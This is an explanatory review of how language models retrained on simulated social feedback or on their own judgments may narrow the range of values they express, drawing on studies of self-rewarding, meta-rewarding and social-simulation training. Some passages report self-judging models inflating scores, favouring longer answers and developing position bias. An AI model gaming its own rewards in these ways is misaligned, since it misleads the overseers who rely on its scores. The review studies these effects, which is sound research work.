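# Value narrowing in language models retrained on their own simulated social feedback

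## The training loop and what could narrow in it

A language model can supply its own training material. It writes answers, something scores them, and a developer retrains it on the answers that scored best. If the scores come from other language models playing peers, users or bystanders, they are simulated social feedback. Repeating this loop many times may cause value narrowing, in which the model comes to express fewer distinct positions on questions where people disagree.

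In one round of training, the developer asks the model whether to report a friend at work who has been taking money from the shop's till, which nobody else knows about. The model writes ten answers. Seven advise telling the owner, and three advise talking to the friend and telling nobody else. Several language models, each prompted to play a neighbour, rate the answers from 1 to 7. The developer keeps the three best-rated answers, which all happen to advise reporting, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it is more likely to write answers like them. A real round would cover thousands of dilemmas, and the retrained model would then go through another round with new ones.

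Nobody in this story wrote a rule that thieves must face the owner. The push toward reporting could come from the seven-to-three split in the model's answers, the simulated neighbours' preferences, or the way retraining treats a small set of kept answers. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system called Stable Alignment. No published study appears to have run many rounds of such scenes and measured the variety of the model's values after each round, so most of the evidence comes from loops that only partly resemble this one.

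### Values, and three ways they can change

A value is a model's stable tendency to prefer some answers or actions over others on questions where people disagree. This definition is based only on behaviour, so it leaves open whether the model holds the value in any deeper sense. A stance is one of the distinct positions the model can take on such a question, here "report" or "keep quiet".

The idea becomes measurable in the work of Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. For each topic they posed many questions, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o estimate how probable it was that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. A model's value on the topic is the average of those probabilities:

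v(topic) = average over questions and answers of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)]

Questions count only if they ask for a judgment ("Should we stop immigration?") rather than a fact ("What is the current immigration rate?"). Two of the researchers checked 100 classified answers by hand and found 92% agreement.

The effective number of stances measures how varied such a distribution is. It is the exponential of the distribution's entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), and equals 2 when a model splits evenly between two stances and 1 when it always takes the same one. The model in the example, which splits 70% to 30%, has an effective number of 1.84.

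Drift is any change in a model's values over rounds. Narrowing is a fall in the variety of stances the model expresses. Amplification is the growth, from round to round, of a leaning the model already had. In the most familiar example of the loop, a 70% leaning climbs toward 100% and all three happen at once, so people often confuse them. The model's leaning in the theft dilemma could also change in other ways.

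| Share advising "report", before and after | Effective number of stances | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% to 95% | 1.84 to 1.22 | drift, narrowing and amplification |
| 70% to 30% | 1.84 to 1.84 | drift only |
| 70% to 10% | 1.84 to 1.38 | drift and narrowing, with the old leaning reversed |
| 20% to 45% | 1.65 to 1.99 | drift and amplification, with variety rising |

A model can lean toward a stance without taking it in most of its answers. If comparable models advise reporting in 5% of their answers and this one does so in 20%, it leans toward reporting by comparison. Growth from 20% to 45% then strengthens the leaning while making the advice more varied. But when a question has only two stances and the majority stance grows, the other must shrink, so amplification and narrowing are the same thing.

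Experimenters tend to use "amplification" in this comparative sense. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted a trait in a model, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and scored its strength from 1 to 100 after each round. They counted a run as amplification if the score in any round from the fourth on was at least 15 points above the freshly seeded model's. In some of their runs, the trait grew while the model's wording became less predictable, and the output did not collapse into one stock reply. This shows that a trait can grow without the model's range of replies shrinking, although less predictable wording does not necessarily mean a variety of stances.

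Narrowing can also hide from a measure of drift. Suppose the test contains two theft dilemmas, one about a till and one about a library book, and the model at first splits evenly on both. Some rounds later it always advises reporting the till and always advises silence about the book. The average for the topic is still one half, so drift at the level of the topic is zero. Yet anyone who asks either question several times now gets one answer where there used to be two. (This may be an improvement, if the two cases differ in a way that matters. Narrowing is a description and not yet a complaint.)

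### How the retraining works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate a set of answers, in this case the kept ones, by raising the probability it assigns to each, word by word. The answers that the neighbours disliked affect training only by being left out.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the disliked answers too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed training on pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. The quantity that training minimises for each pair is

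−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO began. In words, the chosen answer must gain ground on the rejected one, with both measured from where the reference model had them.

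DPO is a more direct way to pursue an older aim, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. β sets the size of the penalty. One reason for the penalty is to limit over-optimization, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a model learning so much from one reward that it gets worse at what the reward doesn't cover. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason, directly relevant to narrowing, which is that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

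How well it does so depends on β. The best model under this trade-off has a known form, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to

π_ref(answer) × exp(reward/β)

Suppose the neighbours prefer a "report" answer to a "keep quiet" answer in 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which DPO uses to turn preferences into rewards, this is a reward gap of about 0.5. The effect depends on β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.5, the odds of "report" rise by a factor of about 2.7, and a 70% share becomes 86%. With β at 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 148, and 70% becomes 99.7%. A mild preference among the neighbours can therefore nearly eliminate the other stance when the penalty is weak.

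The judge is whatever decides which answers go into training. Here it consists of the simulated neighbours and the rule for keeping the best-rated answers. In self-rewarding training, the judge is the model being trained, and in a mathematics loop it can be a proof checker. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and observed that self-improvement has worked best when a formal verifier provides the scoring signal and worst when the model assesses itself unaided. No verifier exists for the question of the friend and the till, so loops over social dilemmas are closer to the worst case.

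A judge's choice also only compares the answers shown. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives, perhaps because it is clearer or more helpful. If both answers in a pair advise reporting, the model can learn about tone or length from the pair, but little about whether to report.

Bhatia and colleagues found this effect in standard preference data. Chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same stances, and DPO on one such dataset moved no stance on immigration by more than 0.12. SFT had a much larger effect, raising one small Llama model's probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38 when it was trained on a set of real chatbot conversations. But when the researchers deliberately built pairs of answers that differed in stance, preference training did reshape the model's values. The effect of a social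 loop therefore depends heavily on whether the answers the neighbours like differ in stance from the ones they dislike, or only in polish.

### Restarted and continual loops

After each round, the developer chooses which model to train next. In a restarted loop, each round trains a fresh copy of the initial model on answers that the latest model wrote, so only the data carry over. In a continual loop, each round trains the previous round's model further, so the weights carry over as well.

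The example shows why the difference between restarted and continual loops might matter. With β still at 0.5 and the neighbours' preference still at 62%, a restarted loop takes the initial model from 70% to 86% in the first round, then starts from the initial model again and gets the same result in the second. A continual loop that also renews its reference model starts the second round at 86% and ends it at 95%. This arithmetic is idealised, since real training rarely reaches the optimum and a judge's preferences may change. But it shows that if the reference model is renewed every round, the penalty applies only to the change made in that round.

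Roe and colleagues ran both kinds of loop. With continual DPO, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings. When each round restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. They argue that a restarted loop repeatedly copies a target, losing some of it each time, while continual DPO keeps pushing the model toward its predecessor and away from the initial model.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from it about simulated neighbours. First, after the seeding round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from an older model (the initial one or, in one variant, the one a round before the latest). This stood in for users who consistently prefer whatever is newer, so no judge compared the content of the answers. Second, the reference model in each round was the checkpoint from which that round started. Restarting therefore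 reset both the weights and the reference model, and we cannot tell from the comparison which reset was responsible for the difference. The formula above suggests it was the reference model. A developer could test this by carrying the weights forward while keeping the initial model as the reference throughout.

### Why anyone builds such loops

Cost is the plainest reason to use simulated feedback instead of human annotation. Liu and colleagues describe human annotation as prohibitively expensive at scale and uneven in style and quality, and Lambert credits cheap synthetic data with opening up much of the research on training from preferences.

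Another reason to use simulated social feedback is that norms may be hard to write down. People learn them by interacting and adjusting to each other's reactions. Liu and colleagues say that language models, by contrast, train in social isolation and often recite a stock refusal as a result. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) presents simulated societies as a way to gather, at scale, the norms that human interaction conveys implicitly. This hope is reasonable, but it assumes that the simulated agents have learned norms the trained model has not. If they are copies of that model, their reactions can bring out norms it has already learned but are unlikely to supply new ones.

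Synthetic feedback also tends to err differently from human feedback. As a rule of thumb, according to a chapter summary from the publisher Manning, human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. That trade-off can be worthwhile for a single round of training. It looks worse over many rounds, because random errors partly cancel while a consistent bias pushes the model in the same direction each time.

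It is unclear how far commercial models depend on loops like this. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers, 340 of which concern models that generate their own training data or rewards, but in nearly all the work they cover, a human still audits the results. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is not public. He also thinks that human data, varied sources and good filters can largely prevent model collapse, a better-known danger in which models repeatedly trained on model output lose rare content first and quality later.

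### An early statement of the worry

Concern about values in particular predates most of the experiments. *Research agenda* (Pope, April 2023) set out a programme called "Supervising AIs improving AIs", based on Pope's work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler. They expected progress to come from both better algorithms and better training data, with AI systems doing more and more of the work. They tentatively judged the data route riskier, partly because they thought a model gets most of its behaviour from its data. Among the problems they listed were that self-training could amplify undesirable behaviour and that values could drift over repeated rounds of it.

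Their main example has a model clean up its own training corpus by deleting texts it finds factually implausible. If the model starts with a slight bias against some group, it will delete favourable texts about that group a little too often. The next model trains on the remaining texts, becomes more biased, and does the next round of deleting. Pope extended the argument to any mildly held preference or belief, including attitudes to religions and political ideologies. He also applied it to writing style, where a model that regards one style as good writing might come to use little else. He suggested that ChatGPT writing nearly all its poems in one style might be an example.

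The agenda contained no experiment on repeated retraining, and the poetry remark was a guess. It did describe a testable mechanism, which requires that the model biased by the first round also do the deleting in the second. With a fixed outside judge, the same bias would enter every round without growing, although a continual loop could still move the trained model further each time.

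## How simulated social scenes produce training data

Pope's mechanism requires the retrained model to help produce the next round's data. Published methods for training on simulated social scenes differ in whether it does. In some, other models act out the scenes and the model being trained only learns from the record, while in others one model plays every part.

### From a question to a training sample

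Stable Alignment keeps the model in training out of the scenes. Liu and colleagues set up a simulated society as a grid of ten by ten cells, with one language-model agent in each. They ran three such societies, one on GPT-4 and two on older OpenAI models, and drew 9,662 questions from a dataset that Anthropic had released for training on human preferences. Each question goes through the same steps:

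1. An agent looks up the most similar question it has answered before and writes a draft with its old answer in view.
2. It sends the draft to a random subset of the other agents, who each rate it from 1 to 7 and explain the rating.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the comments and stores the new version in its memory, where it constrains later answers.
4. Observer agents, which run on GPT-3.5 and have no memory, rate both the draft and the revision for alignment with social values and for how much they would like to go on talking to the speaker.

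The simulation stops when the product of the two average ratings no longer rises.

The published prompt for drafts gives each agent a number and no personality, so agents within a society differ mainly in their memories. Those memories keep an agent consistent with its earlier opinions, and Liu and colleagues describe each stored answer as a group consensus rather than one agent's view. The rating prompt defines "shared social values" as requiring an answer to be harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. It doesn't list loyalty to a friend, for example, which is the basis for the quieter answer in the theft dilemma.

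The researchers built 169,000 training samples from the recorded interactions (their public releases are smaller, at about 42,000 and 93,800). Imitation samples contain several rated answers to one question. Self-critique samples teach the model to write the explanations that go with ratings. Realignment samples include a bad answer in the instruction and train the model to give a good one, as a defence against prompts meant to override its training.

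For the first and third kinds, training minimises

L(best) + λ · Σ max{ L(best) − L(i) + M · (r_best − r_i), 0 }

where L is the SFT loss of an answer (high when the model finds the answer improbable), r is its rating, M is a constant and the sum runs over the lower-rated answers. The researchers recommend three of these for each best answer and a λ of 0.2. The second term asks that each lower-rated answer become less probable than the best one by a margin that grows with the rating gap, and it drops to zero once the margin is reached. If the neighbours give "report" a 6 and "talk to the friend" a 5, the required margin is a fifth of what an answer rated 1 would get. So the method pushes only gently against a stance that the neighbours dislike only a little.

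The first term, by contrast, trains the model to imitate only the top-rated answer, however small its lead. If "report" wins by one point on every theft dilemma, the model imitates "report" every time. The formula also has no reference model.

Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had tuned to follow instructions, and it improved on the tests they chose. Human raters scored its answers to held-out Anthropic questions at 5.49 out of 10 before this training and 7.35 after. When the prompts also contained a harmful answer as bait, the score rose from 2.52 to 8.23, close to ChatGPT's 8.43. DPO on the same interaction data reached 6.54 without the bait and 5.83 with it. On short stories with a moral and an immoral action, the model picked the moral one 40% of the time before training and 78% after.

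All of these tests have an answer that the testers regard as right, so the tests can't detect narrowing on questions where people disagree. Many of the training questions may also have an answer that most people regard as right. The paper calls them controversial, but the example in its appendix is a request for a way to steal from a cash register without getting caught. Most people would not mind if a model's answers became less varied because it always refused that request.

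It is also unclear how much the society itself contributed. When Liu and colleagues generated the data with a single agent instead of a hundred, the score on the Anthropic questions was 7.22 rather than 7.35, a small gap compared with the spread of more than a point in the ratings. The gap was larger on a test with toxic prompts, where the single-agent version scored 11.5 against 13.7 (higher is better). They attribute the decline to the lone agent having no chance to improve during the simulation.

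Their appendix analyzes diversity by plotting the main verbs of the instructions and the objects of those verbs, and the authors conclude that their data are more varied than Alpaca's instructions or a standard preference dataset. This analysis describes the range of tasks, but a dataset can cover theft, divorce and taxes and still express the same view on each of them every time. The sample outputs hint at uniformity because the trained model's answers to three different questions about taking money from a bank all open with the same six words of apology and refusal. These examples are only anecdotal, but the authors also mention occasional generic replies, which they attribute partly to the model's small size. They warn that simulations with public language models may mostly reflect mainstream value judgments.

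The researchers left the LLaMA model out of the simulation, citing the danger of model collapse. The trained model's own leanings therefore never enter the data, which breaks the circle that Pope described. Any narrowing would be toward the values of the OpenAI models that played the agents and observers.

### One model in every role

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes MATRIX, a system in which one model plays every role in a simulated scene. (A monopolylogue is a show in which one actor plays all the characters.) The model answers a request and then acts out what would happen if somebody followed the answer. For a request about stealing from a bank, the roles are a robber, a member of staff, a policeman and the money, because objects count as roles too. The model also acts as referee, rejecting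 implausible actions, deciding which characters learn of which events and commenting on the harm done. At the end it summarises the consequences, criticises its first answer and rewrites it.

The rewritten answers, along with dialogues from the simulation, become supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. Pang and colleagues used 6,000 ordinary requests and 6,000 harmful ones, and started from open models without safety training. They describe no step that compares several answers and keeps the best, so a bias in the model's self-criticism reaches the weights with nothing to counter it. They say the method creates no new knowledge but activates norms the model had already absorbed.

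In harmlessness tests on one dataset, GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the tuned 30-billion-parameter model in 84% of comparisons and the untuned one in 6%. The researchers also trained the model on only parts of the data and let it run the simulation again before answering, a test more relevant to a repeated loop. After training only on harmless answers, the model beat the untuned one in 89.3% of comparisons when it replied directly, but in just 21.4% when it simulated first. Adding the ordinary requests to the training data raised the second figure to 63.3%, and adding the simulation dialogues raised it to 95.6%.

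One round of training on its own corrected answers can therefore make a model a worse simulator, and the next round would start from that worse model. The dialogues seem to prevent this. Pang and colleagues take the 95.6% as a sign that the model can keep improving itself, but they had changed the weights only once. They ran the second simulation while the model was answering and did not train it further afterwards.

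Later systems added an explicit judge. Several use SOTOPIA, an environment in which two characters with private goals talk to each other, for example a buyer and a seller haggling over a car. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) filtered such conversations by language-model ratings and trained a 7-billion-parameter model partly by behaviour cloning (imitating a stronger agent) and partly by self-reinforcement (imitating its own highly rated conduct). The trained model matched a GPT-4-based agent at reaching social goals. However, the language-model raters overestimated agents trained specifically for social interaction, which is a problem for any loop that uses one kind of judge for both training and evaluation.

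*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a real loop. A Qwen-2.5-7B model plays both characters, who have separate personas and goals but share a transcript. When the conversation ends, GPT-5 scores each character on seven criteria, including whether it reached its goal, kept its secret, obeyed social rules and preserved the relationship. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, then raises the probability of utterances that led to better-than-expected scores.

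The training made one pass through about 3,200 conversations in batches of 16, or roughly 200 batches. This kind of reinforcement learning updates the model after each batch, and the updated model plays the next conversations, so each batch is a small round in a continual loop with a fixed outside judge. The PPO objective, as the paper prints it, limits how far each update can move the model from the version just before it. Like a reference model that the developer renews every round, this limit does little to keep the model near its starting point, although the very low learning rate kept each step small.

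In 100 test conversations with the untrained model, the trained one scored moderately higher on the rewarded criteria. It gained more on traits that nobody had rewarded directly, most of all on seeking compromise. In one scene, a character wants fried chicken and her friend wants to eat healthily, and the model proposes chicken tonight and a salad bar tomorrow. If it used to hold out or walk away in such scenes, its conduct has drifted. Testing whether it has also narrowed would require running the same scene many times to see whether the model still sometimes holds out. The reported scores measure how strongly a trait shows, so they don't answer this question. GPT-5 was also the evaluator, so the warning from SOTOPIA-π applies.

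A model's conversations with itself can also become training data without any feedback. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to take on characters such as sarcastic, loving or malicious. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters. They first used DPO to train the model to prefer a stronger model's in-character answers over its own ordinary ones. The resulting model then wrote 10,000 reflections on itself and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The training ended with one pass of SFT on all of this text.

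The researchers repeatedly had each model pick one of two traits from a list of about 150 (pedantic or supportive, for instance) and act accordingly. Another model guessed which trait it had picked, and from 25,000 such choices the researchers computed Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. After training, the ratings were much further apart. On the standard Elo scale, a trait rated 100 points above its rival wins 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above wins 91%. If we treat the two traits as two stances, a hypothetical widening of the gap from 100 to 400 points would reduce the effective number of stances from 1.92 to 1.36. The three models' trait rankings also became more alike, with their average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

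This is the closest any of these methods comes to measuring narrowing, and it shows marked narrowing. But the training was meant to give the models a definite character. The comparison also covers both stages, so it doesn't show how much the self-conversations contributed. The traits mostly concern manner, so a pedantic model and a supportive one might both advise reporting the friend. Maiya and colleagues did find that the conversations had far more varied prose than the reflections, and they think this variety made model collapse less severe.

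### Revising an answer and retraining a model

These papers use words like "iterative" both for revising answers within a simulation and for retraining the model. In a simulation, an agent can revise an answer many times without any change to its weights. Anything it learns is stored in its prompt or memory and disappears when the simulation ends. Retraining makes a change permanent by updating the weights.

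| Method | Who plays the roles | Who judges | How often the weights are retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, Stable Alignment | 100 agents running on outside models | peers, then GPT-3.5 observers | one run with three stages |
| Pang and colleagues, MATRIX | the model in training | the same model, by criticising its answer | one SFT run |
| Wang and colleagues, SOTOPIA-π | a stronger agent and the model in training | language-model raters | two kinds of step, cloning and self-reinforcement |
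| Jiang and colleagues, One Model, All Roles | the model in training | GPT-5 | an SFT start, then roughly 200 small batches |
| Maiya and colleagues, Open Character Training | the model in training, talking to itself | nobody, though a written list of traits guides the first stage | DPO once, then SFT once |

Suppose revision turns a seven-to-three split in answers to the theft dilemma into nine to one. If a developer trains on the revised answers once, the model picks up that loss of minority answers once. For the loss to compound, the developer has to repeat the loop, and only Jiang and colleagues' method repeats it more than a few times. Its rounds are so small, though, that they are hard to compare with the full rounds in the theft example. We therefore learn much more from the social methods about what a model is trained on in a single round than about what ten rounds would do to it.

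### What a simulation loses before anyone judges

Several studies suggest that simulated groups give a judge less variety to choose from than real ones would.

The loss can begin with the cast. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models invent participants for a chatroom. Professionals made up between 26.6% and 62.2% of the invented roles, depending on the model, against 10.4% of the world's workers. Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers make up 40.2% of the world's workers, but no model gave them more than 6.4% of the roles. Books have a similar slant, and the researchers suspect that the models picked it up there. If a developer asks such a model to invent the neighbours in the theft dilemma, the panel will contain plenty of engineers and hardly any farmhands. (Whether a model would give the farmhand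 different opinions is another matter.)

The conversations were also more uniform than human ones. Successive messages were closer in meaning than in two collections of human chats, the tone was more positive, and words of disagreement and negation were rarer. Similarity rose slowly over the first thirty turns. In chatrooms of up to 32 agents running on a small Llama model, messages from different agents grew less alike as the group grew from two to four, then more alike as it grew further. Debate topics, where one would hope for the most disagreement, produced the most similar messages.

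However, Bian and colleagues measured wording and tone rather than stance. "We should report him" and "we should not report him" differ by one word but take opposite stances, and people debating a proposition naturally repeat its terms. The human chats came from paid crowd workers talking to strangers, so they are a poor guide to how neighbours argue about a theft. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were less repetitive and less consistently cheerful than the rest, so the problem may be milder in newer systems.

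Bian and colleagues point to preference training as the cause. In two widely used preference datasets, the preferred answers were more positive than the others and closer in meaning to the prompt, though they acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the same diagnosis in *ODYSSIM*, so they started from a base model, which has had no assistant training, and trained it on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets on human behaviour. Its output came closer to human writing in length, formatting and word choice. Skipping assistant training was not enough on its own, since the 8-billion-parameter base model scored only 26.9 on their index of human simulation before this extra training and 41.1 after it. These results do not show that the range of stances also recovered.

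The evidence about stances comes from debates. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) describes three-way political discussions between a simulated Republican, a simulated Democrat and a "default" agent that represented the model's own leaning. The researchers repeatedly asked each agent to rate its view from 0 to 10. When the default agent favoured one side, the partisan on the other side tended to move substantially toward the opponent's view. Agents drifted toward the model's leaning even when the default agent took no part in the debate.

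This is close to the worry about simulated neighbours. The agents begin with different assigned opinions, and discussion pulls them toward the opinion of the model that plays them all, even without weight changes or selection. A developer who trains on answers given after the discussion would then get less variety than the same model offered at the start. The main results come from GPT-3.5, an old model, and newer ones may hold an assigned opinion better. Liu and colleagues' recordings contain both drafts and revisions, so they could be used to check for the same effect in a training method. A researcher would classify both by stance and compare the effective number of stances before and after the peers comment.

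Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, traced how a loss of this kind enters a model's weights. They simulated SOTOPIA conversations in a "script" mode, where one model knows both characters' goals and writes the whole dialogue, and an "agents" mode, where two separate instances talk and each knows only its own character's goal. When the characters haggled over second-hand goods, 94% of the scripts ended in a deal, compared with 30% of the conversations between agents. Separate agents who could see each other's goals still did significantly worse at bargaining than the scripts, so knowing the other side's goal doesn't fully explain the gap. Writing both characters also seems to make a model more likely to end the dialogue in agreement.

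The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripts it had written and put it back into agents mode, where it now reached a deal in 93% of the conversations. If we count "deal" and "no deal" as two stances, the effective number of stances fell from 1.84 to 1.29 after one round of SFT. The researchers had discarded only incomplete episodes, so no judge had selected the agreeable scripts. The most common outcome also changed from no deal to deal, so the model's outcomes narrowed while its earlier leaning reversed. Scores for reaching one's goals rose in the bargaining scenes, and a developer who watched only those scores would have counted the change as progress.

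The percentages pool many different negotiations, so they don't measure how much outcomes would vary if the same two characters haggled a hundred times. The result applies most directly to data from scripts. Jiang and colleagues let each character speak separately, and MATRIX mostly does too, although Zhou, Su and colleagues count it among the simulations that share too much information between characters. But if the fine-tuned model wrote the conversations for another round, only about one in fourteen would end without a deal, so even a judge who favored firm refusals would rarely find one to reward.

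## What the model's own judgments reward

A judge can only reward stances that still appear in the model's answers. But as long as the model's answers to a question differ, the judge's choices determine which ones the model learns. In self-rewarding training, the model is its own judge, so each round of retraining can also change the standard used in the next round.

### One model as author and judge

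Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built the loop that later work extends. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and used SFT to train it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, each of which explains a score that agrees with a human ranking. They call the result M1. The loop then runs as follows:

1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
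2. M1 writes four answers to each prompt.
3. M1 scores every answer out of 5, three times over, and the scores are averaged. The rubric adds up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The best-scored and worst-scored answers form a pair. A tie yields no pair.
5. DPO on 3,964 such pairs, with β at 0.1, turns M1 into M2.

M2 then went through the same steps and produced 6,942 pairs, which trained M3. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first was ordinary SFT, so the model trained on its own judgments only twice. Each round continued from the previous round's weights, which makes this a continual loop.

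| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | Average answer length (M1 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1.00 |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1.42 |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2.34 |

GPT-4 picked the winning answers on 805 test prompts. Language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the increasing length of the answers may explain part of the gain.

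The model's judging improved even though the pairs contained hardly anything resembling an example of judging. The gain was small, but it shows that training a model on answers can change how it scores them, as Pope's mechanism requires. In this case, the model's scores moved closer to human rankings of general quality. None of these figures measures the variety of values. A model could double its win rate while its advice on the theft dilemma became more varied, became less varied or did not change.

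The loop is also less self-contained than its name suggests, because it used a fixed prompt writer and relied on Claude 2 to compare successive checkpoints and decide when a training run should stop. The scores also depend heavily on the judging prompt. Before any training in judging, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the additive rubric, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that asked it to choose among five levels of quality.

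The rubric doesn't mention stances, but it might still favour one. An answer earns the fourth point by addressing the question "directly and comprehensively" from an AI assistant's perspective. An answer to the theft dilemma that sets out both options could therefore outscore one that commits to either, which would move the model toward a neutral stance. This is a guess, which a researcher could check by classifying the chosen and rejected answers by stance.

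*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added direct training for the judge. One model, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to a prompt and judges each of them eleven times. It then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own judgments of the same answer and picking the one that follows the rubric better. DPO trains the model on both the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgments. To keep answers from growing longer, each answer pair uses the shortest high-scoring answer as the preferred one and the longest low-scoring answer as the rejected one. Over four rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for self-rewarding training with the same length control.

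The model's judgments also became more biased. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge at first preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time, but after one round it did so 98% of the time. The average score the model gave to a fixed model's answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also became more likely to prefer whichever judgment came first in its prompt. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they say this position bias hindered further improvement in the third.

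If we treat "generous" and "strict" as two stances on how to mark an answer, the effective number of stances fell from 1.93 to 1.12 in a single round. Generosity in marking is hardly a moral value, but training on its own verdicts both amplified the model's mild initial leaning and narrowed its range of stances, so that its marking became almost uniform.

### When the answers grow alike

Self-rewarding training can also shrink the difference between the answers a model chooses and those it rejects. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds of this training on Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers from each round. The gap between the two scores shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more alike.

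This weakens training because DPO learns from the difference between the answers in a pair. Its update is proportional to

(1 − σ(r̂)) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here r̂ measures how much the chosen answer has already gained on the rejected one, and each ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more probable. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference in brackets is at most a constant times the distance between the two internal representations. When the answers converge, the two directions nearly cancel and training stalls. They attribute the convergence to the loss of diversity that other researchers have observed after reinforcement learning.

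This stalling could slow the narrowing of a spread of stances. Suppose the judge always prefers "report" to "talk to the friend", and the model writes seven answers per prompt, as it did in this study. A pair can train the model away from "talk to the friend" only if at least one of the seven answers takes that stance. This happens for 92% of prompts when the stance has a 30% share, 30% of prompts at a 5% share, and only 7% at a 1% share. The pressure against the stance weakens as it becomes rarer, although nothing brings it back.

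Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that would remove this brake. In each round, both the initial and current models answer the prompts, and the lowest-scored answer becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores any of these above its own best answer, the highest-scored one becomes the chosen answer. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

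After two rounds of this method, Llama 3.1 8B beat its GPT-4 opponent 29.44% of the time. Four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding took about as much computation and reached 19.69%. A version without the future model reached 29.06% in four rounds, so the old rejected answers probably account for most of the improvement.

In the theft dilemma, the initial model would keep giving the quieter answer for 92% of prompts, no matter how rarely the current model gave it, and the judge could reject it again in every round. Roe and colleagues also took rejected answers from older models in the DPO runs where they saw traits grow. Wang and colleagues tested helpfulness, knowledge, mathematics and coding, so the claim that their remedy would speed up narrowing is still a prediction. Classifying their training pairs by stance would be an easy first test.

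### A loop aimed at a value

These loops are designed to improve general quality, and any effect on values is a by-product. In *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025) used one to train directly for a value they call Collective Agency, which they define as the endless expansion of agency. Its four aspects are knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. They worry that ordinary alignment could lead to a "monoculture of thought and behavior", and hope that a more open-ended value will let different value systems coexist.

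Their model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, wrote eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts with an instruction explaining Collective Agency, then gave each answer a single score for how well it embodied all four aspects. A reinforcement-learning method called GRPO made answers more probable if they scored above the average for their prompt. The researchers removed the instruction during this update so that the model would learn to answer this way without being told to. The updated model then wrote and scored the next batch, so a change in how it interpreted the value could affect later scores.

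GPT-4.1 compared the trained and original models' answers to 100 held-out prompts and judged which better reflected Collective Agency. It chose the trained model's answer in 87.2% of cases and the original's in 12.8%, not counting cases where its verdict changed with the order of the answers. Scores on instruction following, mathematics and science questions barely changed.

This is clear evidence that the model drifted toward a chosen value after training on its own scores. It doesn't show whether the model's stances narrowed, partly because few of the prompts involve questions people disagree about. One prompt is a request for a plan to digitise a community archive. The original model planned the scanning competently, and the trained model also proposed asking the community which formats it needed and sharing a draft for comment. GPT-4.1 praised this as community engagement.

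The scoring rule also doesn't reward variety. If the model rates one kind of answer as best embodying the four aspects, training pushes all eight answers toward it. A value that favors diversity doesn't change this, because the model scores each answer separately, without comparing it to the other seven.

### Which biases change the choice

A bias in how a model rates its own answers changes the training data only if it favours some answers over others. If the model rates every answer two points too high, the same answer still gets the highest score.

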